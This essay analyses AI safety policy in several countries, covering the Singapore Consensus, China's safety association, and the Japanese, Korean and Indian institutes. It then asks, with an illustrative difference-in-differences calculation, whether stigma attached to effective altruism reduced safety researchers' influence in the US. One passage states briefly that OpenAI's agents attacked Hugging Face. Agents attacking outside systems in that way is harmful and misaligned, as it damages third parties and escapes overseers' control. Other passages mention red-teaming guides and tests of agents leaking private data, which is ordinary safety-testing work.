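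The authors avoided policy questions, as the International AI Safety Report did, and this made agreement easier. A Chinese professor and an OpenAI employee can both want better tests without agreeing on who should have to run them.

Some participants had faced criticism in Washington over their EA ties. The published list includes Jeff Alstott of RAND and Dan Hendrycks. Neither that list nor the following year's includes any US federal officials.

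### The 2026 edition

The group met again on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, and issued a new edition in July. The committee grew from eight to 14, and most of the new members came from China and Singapore.

| Workplace | Committee in 2025 | Committee in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 5 | 6 |
| China | 2 | 5 |
| Singapore | 1 | 3 |

Lee Wan Sie of IMDA joined the committee, so a state official now helps steer the work as well as write it. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, also joined.

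IMDA supplied four of the secretariat's seven members, Concordia AI of Beijing two, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) one. The first edition listed Tegmark under MIT, and the second lists him under FLI. Politico had written about FLI's links to EA in 2022, and four years later IMDA, a government agency, was running a secretariat with FLI. Singapore's officials either did not know about those links or did not mind them.

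*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made societal resilience a fourth area of research, after treating it in 2025 as a short part of the section on control. Bengio and colleagues made the change because a year of accidents and misuse had shown that prevention often fails. For example, if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. They estimate that these open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

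Research on resilience assumes that some dangerous models will get out. It includes tools that repair software faster than attackers can exploit it, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and a shared system for reporting accidents. It also includes ways to identify AI agents online, so that people can trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.

A companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, which follow an agent from design to daily use:

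1. In design, developers give the agent only the permissions it needs, give it an identity that others can trace, and keep records that an auditor can check.
2. In testing and deployment, they validate the agent before relying on it, make it resistant to attack, and check that groups of agents behave stably together.
3. In operation, they monitor the agent, make sure they can interrupt it, keep its behaviour understandable, and leave people in charge.

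The report appeared in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Several of the principles apply directly to that accident, especially those on permissions and interruption. But Bengio and colleagues admit that some of the principles are much more mature than others, and that work on groups of agents is still at the research stage.

The 2026 edition is also more alarming than the International AI Safety Report published five months earlier. Bengio and colleagues warn that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible "within months or years." They give prominence to automated AI research and want outside authorities to have secure ways to learn how companies use AI internally. The EU's code of practice no longer listed automated AI research as a separate item, so safety researchers got more on this subject into the Singaporean text than into the European one. The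 Singaporean text is not binding, however, which makes it easier to include such warnings.

The paper acknowledges that its contributors disagreed about how to rank the research priorities. This is a serious weakness in a document about priorities. A funder with money for two projects learns that experts support dozens, but not which two to choose.

The Consensus also says that many recent accidents were preventable with existing methods, but that companies lacked the incentives to use them. If that is right, companies need more research less than they need a reason to use those methods, such as a law or the threat of a lawsuit, which the Consensus cannot provide.

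### What Singapore has paid for and tested

Singapore began spending on trustworthy AI before the first conference. Its safety institute combines IMDA with the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, a S$50 million (about US$39 million) grant has funded the centre's work since October 2022, the month before FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT.

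A second programme also came too early to have resulted from the Consensus. AI Singapore's *AI RESEARCH-GOVERNANCE* (2025) describes a national research programme that offers up to S$1.2 million per project and has "alignment and safety" as one of its three themes. The programme announced the grants on 15 April 2025, eleven days before the conference.

In January 2026 Singapore's government set aside S$1 billion for public AI research between 2025 and 2030. Responsible AI is one of four priorities for the new research centres, and AI that uses less computing power is another, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*. The plan continues an earlier round of more than S$500 million, so there is little reason to credit the Consensus with it.

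In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), the minister for digital development said she was encouraged by "offers of funding" for projects the Consensus had prioritized. This is the clearest evidence of money tied to the Consensus, but neither the donors nor the amounts are public. If the offers become grants, the researchers will have influenced what other scientists work on, which is about as much as a research agenda can achieve.

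Teo also announced a scheme to accredit private companies that test AI systems, because businesses want their systems tested but don't know which testers to trust. The scheme fits the Consensus's call for more independent checks, but it is also a natural extension of AI Verify, the government's existing testing initiative.

The institute's own tests mostly concern reliability. It worked with Japan's institute to translate local safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, into other languages. This matters in Singapore, which has four official languages, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Malay. With South Korea's institute, it tested whether AI agents leak private data while doing routine office work. It also ran a challenge in which people from 14 countries tried to make AI applications reveal data in English and in regional languages.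 These are useful tests of everyday failures, but they reveal little about whether people could lose control of an advanced model.

Teo explained in her speech why the state wants this work. Singapore can't outspend the largest AI powers, so it hopes to attract companies and researchers by being a place where people trust AI. She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She also mentioned loss of control, but her four main concerns were trust, cybersecurity, jobs and dependence on foreign systems.

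The state had already decided the purpose of safety when the researchers chose most of the Consensus's content. Officials may also have contributed to that content. Before the second conference, Teo agreed in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* that systems of several AI agents would come up that year, and the 2026 edition covered them.

Singapore can also use the Consensus in talks with other governments. According to TechNode Global, the organisers planned to base a ministerial meeting on digital trust on it in 2025. *Strengthening global AI safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website, recommends it to governments as a research roadmap, though this doesn't show that any government has followed it. In September 2026 Singapore asked the UN for common rules and testing standards, and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes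 UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). That proposal covers policy, which the scientists had avoided.

Singapore has also made agreements with AI companies. CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reports that IMDA announced a partnership with Microsoft on AI safety in June 2026. On 14 October the digital ministry signed a memorandum with Anthropic on evaluating the company's models. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) reports that Singapore doesn't get priority access to unreleased models. Its institute is therefore in a weaker position than the British one, which has tested some of Anthropic's models before release.

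Singapore signed the memorandum about three weeks after a memo attacking Anthropic's chief executive for his links to EA began to circulate in the White House. The timing would have been awkward if EA stigma had reached Singapore's officials, but they had strong reasons to sign anyway. More than 1,500 of the government's technology staff use Anthropic's coding tool, and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion investment round in the company in February. GIC's stake also creates a conflict of interest, since the state will help to evaluate products from which it hopes to profit. There is no direct evidence of what Singapore's officials think about EA.

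### China's association and its members

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. The fullest account of it is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources. Guest worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which grew out of the EA-linked pollster Rethink Priorities, and Elmgren later contributed to the Singapore Consensus. They may have been inclined to see the association as a success for people like themselves, though they are frank about its limits.

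The association is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Forming a coalition meant the government did not have to choose between them. In 2024, groups in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become China's official safety institute, and some set up websites that presented them as already having that role.

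In June 2025 the association appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. The association itself does not test AI models, but some of its members do, both for output that the Chinese government considers harmful and for catastrophic risks such as help with dangerous chemicals.

The association's main job is to represent China abroad. Its name reflects this, since the English version puts "safety" before "development" and the Chinese version puts "development" first. Similarly, the English text of a statement it shared in Paris calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese text calls for early warning but mentions no thresholds. A threshold is more demanding than a warning because a developer may have to stop when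 a model reaches it. This may be loose translation, but both differences make the association look more concerned with safety in English than in Chinese.

### Domestic origins and foreign contacts

The association's founders had standing in China long before foreigners began to discuss safety institutes. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Andrew Yao has received a public letter of praise from President Xi Jinping. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on a set of AI principles in 2019 and later publicly championed the association, although its website did not mention her.

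Official interest in controlling AI also originated in China. In 2021 a science ministry committee that Xue chaired published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control at all times. But the rules that the government enforced between 2021 and 2023, which covered recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, were largely meant to stop content that it considered politically harmful. After the pandemic the government also wanted AI to help the economy grow, so the final rules on generative AI gave development and safety equal weight.

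Foreign researchers contributed mainly by giving Chinese scientists a public platform, a model to copy and, possibly, timely encouragement. In May 2023 several leading Chinese scientists signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. China then took part in the Bletchley Park summit, where Britain and the United States announced their institutes. At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, Tegmark's comments led several Chinese panellists to say that they would like an institute too.

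Singer and colleagues believe that the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement and the summit helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy. Signing the statement seems to have helped Chinese scientists' cause, or at least not to have hurt it. In California, opponents of SB 1047 used the Center's involvement to discredit the bill. The comparison is limited because the Chinese signatories were asking for attention, while the Californian sponsors were asking for a law that would cost companies money.

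In July 2024, the Chinese Communist Party's leadership set the goal of creating an AI safety supervision system. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, so the leaders may not have had runaway AI in mind. Still, people who wanted a safety institute could now cite a party decision as well as the British example.

The founders did not simply adopt foreign researchers' opinions, either. Bengio has warned that publishing the weights of powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu replied in a newspaper article that openness makes problems easier to find. Many of China's leading developers publish their models' weights, so her position also suits Chinese industry.

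### What changed in Chinese rules

In December 2024, two months before the association launched, 17 Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent signed safety commitments. The commitments came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, and are a domestic counterpart to the promises companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed the Seoul promises at the time, and two more joined in Paris.

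Singer and colleagues treat the domestic version as a success for China's safety advocates. It attracted far more companies than the foreign one, and the association's member bodies had helped spread such ideas in China. But the commitments predate the association, so it can't take credit for them. They are also voluntary, and signing may have been an easy way to please a ministry.

Most of the evidence of an effect on binding rules is in the words China's leaders use. In April 2025 the party's Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. In July 2026 Xi called for laws and much the same three systems to ensure that AI always stays under human control, according to 24 Chasa's *Си Цзинпин* (2026). Xue's committee had used nearly the same words about human control in 2021.

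This could mean that an adviser's idea reached the president in five years, or that the party already favored control and would have taken this position without an adviser. Outsiders can't tell which, because they don't know how the speech was drafted. The speech therefore doesn't settle how much the association affects domestic policy, which Singer and colleagues regarded as an open question in 2025.

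Xi gave his 2026 speech at an AI conference in Shanghai, where China also announced a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in the city. The conference chair's statement includes a call to balance development and security, but its first three points concern innovation, the spread of AI through the economy, and open source (World Artificial Intelligence Conference, 2026). Although safety researchers have supplied some of the language of Chinese policy, the government's agenda is still mainly growth.

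American policy limits the association's work abroad. The US government has put one of the association's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on a list that restricts trade with it, and American officials fear that joint work on safety could improve dangerous Chinese technology. Singapore has nonetheless worked with the academy on testing models for weaknesses. None of these obstacles involves EA. Singer and colleagues do not mention EA, but they were not looking for it, so the omission does not show whether the EA name would hurt anyone in Beijing.

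### Japan

In February 2024, Japan became the first of the five countries to open a body called an AI Safety Institute. It is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cybersecurity and software skills. The institute's first director, Akiko Murakami, had worked in industry on language technology and data.

Its early publications were guides for companies. One from September 2024 explains what to check in an AI system, including toxic output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and data quality. A companion guide explains how to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Both would be useful to a bank that wants to use a chatbot, but neither is mainly about models that might escape human control.

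The institute has some involvement with catastrophic risk. Murakami and a colleague took part in the first Singapore conference, and another member contributed to the second edition of the Consensus. But its project with Singapore on safety benchmarks is closer to its main job, helping AI systems work properly in Japanese and other languages.

Japan's government chose a cooperative approach to AI before the institute existed. In 2023 Japan led the G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced voluntary guidelines for developers of advanced AI. In 2025 it passed a law to promote AI that lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, but contains no penalties. Safety researchers in Japan supply methods for this approach. Their institute has access to government and industry, but the law gives the institute's recommendations little force.

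### South Korea

South Korea is the only one of the five countries with a law aimed at the safety of very large models. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Its rules on very large models apply to those trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

Companies that meet the threshold must do three things:

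- They identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life.
- They set up a way to monitor and respond to safety accidents.
- They report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

These duties resemble parts of the EU's safety chapter, but the penalties are much smaller. The ministry can order a company that breaches these duties to comply, and can fine it up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if it ignores the order. The maximum fine in the EU is at least €15 million. The Korean government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Such a fine would hardly matter to a large AI company, although a public order from the ministry might.

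President Biden's 2023 order used the same figure of 10^26 operations, which remains in Korean law and California's SB 53. Korean legislators may have borrowed it or reached it another way, but the threshold that some safety researchers supported for the United States is in force in South Korea.

The Act has proved durable. Parliament adopted it three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and after Yoon's removal a president from the rival party let it take effect on schedule. Lawmakers from both parties had supported it, wanting to promote Korea's AI industry as well as regulate it. Much of the Act deals with research funding, data centres and training, which appealed to companies.

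South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory. The Act gives it a legal basis, which the British institute still lacks. Kim Myuhng-joo, its first director, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The institute's joint test with Singapore concerned leaks of private data, a more ordinary problem than the catastrophes the Act's threshold is meant to address.

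South Korea wrote a safety duty into law within two months of its institute's opening, so the institute is very unlikely to have set the agenda. Its role is probably to supply the tests that make the duty workable. Other researchers may have influenced the drafting, but establishing that would require a study of Korean parliamentary records.

### India

India announced its institute in January 2025, just before the Paris summit. It follows a hub-and-spoke design, in which the electronics and IT ministry's national AI programme coordinates universities and other partners that do the research. Singer and colleagues note that France and Canada also divided the work among existing organisations. They add that the Indian and French announcements did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control.

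India's main concerns are inclusion and everyday harm. Its AI programme has supported projects on biased algorithms, deepfakes, privacy and auditing. In a country with hundreds of languages, a model that works badly for most of the population is a larger problem today than one that deceives its testers. The government has said that existing laws can handle most AI risks for now.

India has some part in the discussion of loss of control, since an official of its electronics and IT ministry contributed to the 2026 Consensus. It also hosted the February 2026 summit, whose organisers chose the word "impact" where Britain had used "safety". The state set this agenda to suit its own needs, and Indian researchers supply methods for it. Safety researchers from Berkeley or London would recognise only part of it as their field.

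There is no evidence either way on whether EA stigma affected an institute or a law in Japan, South Korea or India. Two of the institutes work mainly on subjects that EA donors do not especially favour, so nobody has a reason to attack them by calling them EA. South Korea has a law that binds developers of very large models, and an opponent of it would have had a reason to use the label, but the disputes in English-language coverage were about costs to start-ups and unclear definitions.

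### The network of institutes

Singapore, Japan and South Korea, but not China or India, were founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The United States was its first chair, so the other members had reason to worry when Trump took office two months later.

The founding director of the American institute soon resigned, and the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Singer and colleagues, $3.8 million of the early American funding for the network was to come through the US Agency for International Development, which the administration then largely dismantled. The agency's opponents were targeting foreign aid in general, and the network lost this money incidentally.

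The network has since become the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Like the American institute, it no longer has "safety" in its name. "Measurement" accurately describes its members' joint work. In one exercise they tested AI agents in several languages, for which Singapore used Moonshot, its own open-source testing tool.

The new name may help the institutes keep working with the Americans, who dislike talk of safety but still want good tests. It could also make catastrophic risk easier to neglect, since members can spend years measuring translation errors and data leaks without disagreement. The members' published joint tests with Singapore already tend to focus on problems like these. They did so before anyone in Washington was regularly attacking effective altruism, so EA stigma is an unlikely cause.

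## What the comparison can and cannot show about the cost of stigma

After the FTX and OpenAI scandals, safety researchers gained more influence in Brussels and London than in Washington. That gap would measure the harm done by EA stigma only if nothing else had contributed to it, and many other factors did. Economists' standard method for this kind of problem can't settle the question here, but it does show what one has to assume to blame the gap on stigma, and how much the answer changes when those assumptions change.

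### Comparing two changes

Difference-in-differences estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose a city raises its minimum wage and its restaurants then employ 2% fewer people, while restaurants in the next city, where wages stayed the same, cut 5% of their jobs that year. The estimated effect is −2 − (−5) = +3 percentage points, so the wage rise may have saved jobs, although the 2% drop alone would suggest that it did harm.

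For EA stigma, the formula is:

(US after − US before) − (abroad after − abroad before)

Each term is a score for safety researchers' influence. A negative result means that their influence grew less in the United States than abroad.

The subtraction removes whatever affected every country equally, such as the excitement about ChatGPT, but it also removes any harm the scandals did equally everywhere. A researcher in Oxford could lose an FTX grant as easily as one in Washington, and if such losses hurt influence equally in both places, the subtraction gives zero. Even a perfect estimate would show only the extra harm in the United States.

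The estimate needs three assumptions:

- Without the scandals, influence would have changed by the same amount in the United States and abroad.
- Events in one place did not affect influence in the other.
- There is a clear line between places where EA stigma could do harm and places where it couldn't.

### A worked example

The scores below are illustrative. They run from 0 (none) to 3 (about as much as researchers could hope for), and most could reasonably be a point higher or lower. October 2022 is the last month before FTX collapsed. The example leaves out Asia to keep the arithmetic short.

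| Place and date | Access | Content | Force | Durability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 2022 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| United States, February 2025 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| United States, November 2026 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| EU, October 2022 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| EU, February 2025 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| EU, November 2026 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Britain, October 2022 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
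| Britain, February 2025 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Britain, November 2026 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The force scores for 2026 show how the judgements work. The EU gets 2 because the AI Office has strong powers but has not fined anyone. Britain gets 1 because its institute has money and staff but no power over companies. The United States also gets 1, because California can fine developers but the federal government has only a voluntary accord.

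By February 2025, the American total had risen by 1 point, the EU's by 6 and Britain's by 7. The average rise abroad was 6.5, so the estimate is 1 − 6.5 = −5.5, on a scale with a maximum of 12. The next table repeats the calculation with other choices. In the rows where Britain counts as exposed, the estimate is the average of the American and British changes minus the EU's change.

| Outcome | Britain counts as | To February 2025 | To November 2026 |
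|---|---|---|---|
| All four measures (maximum 12) | Unexposed | −5.5 | −3.5 |
| All four measures (maximum 12) | Exposed | −2 | −2.5 |
| Access only (maximum 3) | Unexposed | −2 | −1 |
| Access only (maximum 3) | Exposed | −1 | −0.5 |
| Force only (maximum 3) | Unexposed | −1 | −0.5 |
| Force only (maximum 3) | Exposed | −0.5 | −1 |

Every result is negative, so with these scores America does worse however one groups the countries, but the size of the gap varies. Moving the end date to November 2026 cuts it from 5.5 to 3.5, mainly because California and New York passed laws in the meantime. Counting only the federal government lowers the American total in November 2026 from 6 to about 3 and widens the gap to 6.5.

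Counting Britain as exposed narrows the overall gap, because Britain's high scores are then grouped with America's. But it widens the gap on force by November 2026, because Britain has no frontier AI law and the EU is the only unexposed case left. If Britain counts as unexposed, replacing access with force halves the gap at both dates.

The strangest result comes from the period between February 2025 and November 2026, which includes the campaign against EA. America gains 4 points and the other two gain 2 on average, so the estimate is +2. It is more likely that the EU and Britain already had the top score for access and could not rise further on that measure, while American states passed their laws for unrelated reasons, than that the attacks helped. Counting only the federal government changes the estimate to −1. Because its sign depends on whether the states are included, the estimate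 is weak evidence of the campaign's effect.

### How the assumptions hold up

The influence of AI safety researchers was already developing differently in Europe and the United States before FTX collapsed. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act 19 months earlier, while Congress had nothing comparable under way. Researchers who compare two groups before and after an event normally plot several years of earlier data to check that the groups were following similar trends. Here there is almost no earlier data, because governments had barely started to make policy on advanced AI. ChatGPT came out within three weeks of FTX's collapse, so nearly all of that policymaking falls in the "after" period.

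American pressure violates the second assumption. Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in Paris, American diplomats objected to the EU's draft code, and Ted Cruz accused a British nonprofit of breaking American law on foreign agents. In 2026 American export controls briefly stopped Britain's institute from getting new Anthropic models. If this pressure reduced researchers' influence abroad, it lowered the foreign scores, and the comparison understates the American loss. But most of the pressure came from a dislike of regulation, so one can't simply attribute the extra loss to EA stigma.

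Success abroad also raised the American score a little, because the Californian experts whose report fed into SB 53 had drawn on the International AI Safety Report. The result would be biased the other way if researchers who found Washington hostile took jobs in London or Brussels instead, since each move would lower the American score and raise the foreign one. Nobody seems to have counted how many did.

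The distinction between exposed and unexposed places is just as doubtful. EA developed partly in Oxford, and British newspapers reported the taskforce's links to EA before the Bletchley Park summit. People in Brussels had read about EA and FTX in 2022. Calling these places unexposed because the EA name did little harm there would assume what the comparison is supposed to test.

People also change their affiliation. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay reposted on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. A survey that asked for their affiliation would count them as unexposed to the stigma, although an opponent with access to old grant records could still connect them to effective altruism.

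### What else differs between the countries

Four other differences could produce the same gap without any help from EA's reputation.

American AI rules impose costs on American companies, which employ voters and pay for campaigns, while the EU's rules for the most capable models impose costs mostly on foreign companies. France and Germany turned against binding rules in November 2023, when each had a promising domestic developer to protect. They behaved roughly as Washington did, and EA had little to do with it. However, California passed SB 53 even though most of the leading AI companies are based there.

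Differences between countries may reflect which party governs. In June 2024, seven months after the OpenAI board crisis and more than a year after FTX collapsed, the United States had stronger binding requirements than the European Union or Britain. Biden's order required American developers to share their test results, while the EU's AI Act had not yet entered into force and Britain had no law. The United States lost that lead when Trump took office and repealed the order, so the timing fits the election much better than it fits FTX. The American states that have passed frontier AI laws are also all run by Democrats. But party doesn't explain everything, since Conservative and Labour governments in Britain both kept the country's AI institute and neither passed a law.

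The EU and the United States differ in whether experts get to draft rules. The AI Act left a gap and required the Commission to have a code written to fill it, so somebody had to choose people to write it. In Congress, members' staff write the bills, and researchers have to persuade them one office at a time. California did create a formal role for experts when Governor Newsom asked for their advice after vetoing SB 1047, and some of their ideas reached the law within a year.

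Safety researchers' influence also depends on how far their government treats AI safety as a matter of national security. Britain's institute kept its researchers by emphasising weapons and cyberattacks, and the White House became more interested in testing models after Mythos proved good at finding security flaws. This cause is hard to separate from EA stigma. If researchers talk about hackers to avoid being called doomers, the security framing is partly a result of the stigma, and comparing only countries with similar framing would then miss part of the stigma's cost.

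Three places are too few to calculate how much each of the four rival causes contributed, but the evidence can still make some interpretations of the record more plausible than others.

### Was stigma costly in America?

If stigma did great damage, most of it would be invisible. A senator's office might not answer an email, or a graduate student with an old EA Forum account might decide not to apply. The shortage of documented cases is therefore equally consistent with great damage and with none.

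There is some evidence for this reading. NIST staff reportedly objected to hiring Paul Christiano partly because of his EA links, and officials discouraged a meeting between Dario Amodei and Trump. People inside the movement also act as though the name hurts them. In *EA adjacency as FTX trauma*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one contributor guesses that many people call themselves "EA adjacent" because they fear that listeners will discount the views of anyone who seems committed to a side, as they would a New York Yankees fan's prediction that the Yankees will win the World Series. The contributor leaves open whether this fear is reasonable, so the discussion shows that insiders expect a penalty but doesn't show that officials impose one.

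The evidence on access points the other way. In early 2024, after both scandals, VentureBeat asked people in AI and policy about EA's influence in Washington and found that critics worried it was growing. Mark Beall, who had led AI policy at the Defense Department, said that officials had been working on AI risk long before effective altruists arrived and were not being duped. If he was right, researchers' ties to EA mattered less to officials than either side thought.

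By the autumn of 2026, some advocates had more invitations than they could easily handle. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Soares used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. That autumn he went to Washington to meet one representative, and about six members of Congress came through the room, asking how much time they had and what to do. His institute has taken Open Philanthropy grants, so he is the sort of person the stigma should keep out. But thezvi sides with the advocates, and says the interest came mainly from Democrats.

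Public opinion didn't follow the White House either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October, after weeks of attacks on EA. In that poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about 8 in 10 said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

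These polls show that no campaign turned the country against AI safety, but one could still have had a smaller effect on Republicans, about half of whom said AI was developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats. Public concern also doesn't necessarily put pressure on politicians. A pollster quoted by thezvi ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues by importance to voters, so a senator could still safely ignore it.

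No one seems to have published an argument, on the EA Forum or elsewhere, that EA stigma kept safety advocates from winning a particular federal law. The claim that the stigma does harm is most convincing for individual careers, where one awkward line on a CV can sway an employer choosing between two good candidates. To extend the claim to policy as a whole, its supporters would need to name a decision that would have gone the other way without the stigma.

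### Was EA a convenient weapon?

This reading has more named supporters, nearly all of them journalists. Forlini writes that Trump and other opponents of regulation attack EA to discredit the wider anxiety about AI before it turns into legislation. The administration feared falling behind China, and feared that a slowdown would bring down a stock market lifted by AI shares. Yáñez-Richards gives similar motives. The Economist's editorial, in Hindustan Times, suggests taking the attacks as a sign of the movement's influence.

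On this account, the administration would have fought AI regulation whoever proposed it, and EA was a convenient target because it had rich backers and unusual opinions. The timing fits, because the campaign peaked after calls for a slowdown and not after any new scandal in the movement. Biden's order also dealt with discrimination and privacy, which matter to rights groups with no tie to EA, and Trump repealed those parts on the same day. If the order had been repealed because of its association with EA, one would expect those parts to have fared better.

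The attackers' methods also suggest that almost any connection to EA would have been enough for them. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in the Stanford Review, a partisan student newspaper, looks at an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026. It traces the letter to EA through two nonprofits that helped organise it. Its evidence against one nonprofit's leader includes his EA Forum account from 2015 and a talk he gave at an EA conference in 2016. A diligent reporter could probably find as much on anyone who has worked in AI safety for a decade, and none of it bears on whether the employees were right.

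Political donations can also hurt the AI industry's reputation. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* describes a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who took money from super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives. An advocacy group that wants strong AI rules helped run the poll, and voters often say such things and then vote for the candidate anyway. Still, the result suggests that people generally dislike rich donors with an interest in AI policy, not only EA's.

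This reading explains why opponents used the EA label, but it doesn't show that the label had no effect. Politicians don't usually repeat an attack that they think is useless. The September memo was also meant for one reader, Trump. If it hardened his opinion, polls of the public wouldn't detect the change, and the effect on federal policy could be large. So the label may have been both convenient for opponents and damaging to the movement. The reading does explain the timing and the choice of targets well, and it makes it unlikely that even a movement with a spotless reputation would have had an easy time in Washington after January 2025.

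### Was influence abroad weak as well?

Someone who cares only about enforceable rules could say that researchers abroad never had much success to explain. Britain's institute can't compel companies, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus aren't binding, and South Korea's fines are tiny. Even the EU hasn't yet fined anyone under its rules for general-purpose models. If researchers everywhere got plenty of meetings but very few enforceable rules, America's poor record needs no special explanation.

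Groups in several countries complain that their own government's measures are too weak, but nobody appears to have used this as an argument about EA's reputation. The argument is a good corrective to lists of committees and summits. Applying it in the worked example reduces the gap to half a point out of 3.

The EU is the main evidence against it. Companies have adopted the researchers' text, and the AI Office followed it closely in its first questions. Enforcement was weak in the first four months, but the two systems still aren't equal, because the EU's maximum fine for a large developer can be hundreds of times higher than California's limit for a single violation.

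The argument also uses what other countries achieved as a guide to what America could have achieved, which is questionable because the leading companies are American. A federal law could govern how they build and test models inside their own laboratories, where the worst accidents of 2026 began. If EA stigma prevented even a modest law of that kind, the loss may outweigh everything researchers won abroad. There is no good evidence that it did, but low scores in other countries can't rule it out.

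### Did academics and officials carry the message abroad?

Bengio chaired the international report and helped to write the EU code. Xue Lan and Andrew Yao lent their standing to China's association, and officials from Singapore's digital agency helped to write the Consensus. Their authority didn't come from EA, so a government could listen to them without taking on the movement's reputation. American advocacy relied heavily on fellowships, think tanks and campaign groups with EA donors behind them. On this reading, the difference was who gave the warnings, and Washington might have listened to the same warnings from other people.

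No one seems to have defended this reading in print, and the cases support it only partially. Britain hired Jade Leung from OpenAI after she had worked at an institute with EA roots, and the EU chose Markus Anderljung from the same institute. Both also made the case for AI safety abroad. Bengio's Turing Award did not protect him from Cruz's criticism. American officials could have relied on Bengio and Stuart Russell at any time, so a lack of respectable academics can't be the whole explanation.

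*Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* reports that a national panel of American adults, surveyed between 2023 and 2025, rated AI scientists lower than climate scientists or scientists in general. This was mainly because people believed AI research was having unintended consequences. The study also found opinions of AI science less politicised, which gives academics some chance of a hearing from both parties.

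The best experiment on messengers also found little effect. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Four groups read a short positive or negative text about AI's effect on the environment, from either a scientist or a journalist. The fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to +100.

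| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The figures are changes compared with the group that read nothing. The content of the message moved opinion by 20 to 30 points, and the choice of messenger moved it by 2 at most. The messenger made a clear difference to only one of the outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, people's preference for a fridge with AI.

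This result counts against the idea that academics have a special power to persuade, at least with the public. It is weaker evidence about EA stigma, because scientists and journalists are both ordinary sources, and neither group had faced months of being called a cult. The experiment also tested ordinary Americans, and a minister who needs to defend an appointment in public may care a great deal about a professor's title even if voters don't. The reading therefore explains access better than it explains content or force, which depend more on a law's procedure and a government's powers than on who gave the advice.

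### Experiments that vary the messenger

The natural next step is an experiment that gives everyone the same warning about AI, randomly changes one line about its author, and asks whether they would agree to a meeting. The line could describe the author as a university researcher, a researcher with a Coefficient Giving grant, or a researcher who belongs to the effective altruism movement. Any difference in the answers would then come from the affiliation. The experiment would need roughly 400 people per version to detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who would agree. Congress has only 535 members, so the experiment would have to recruit from its thousands of staff.

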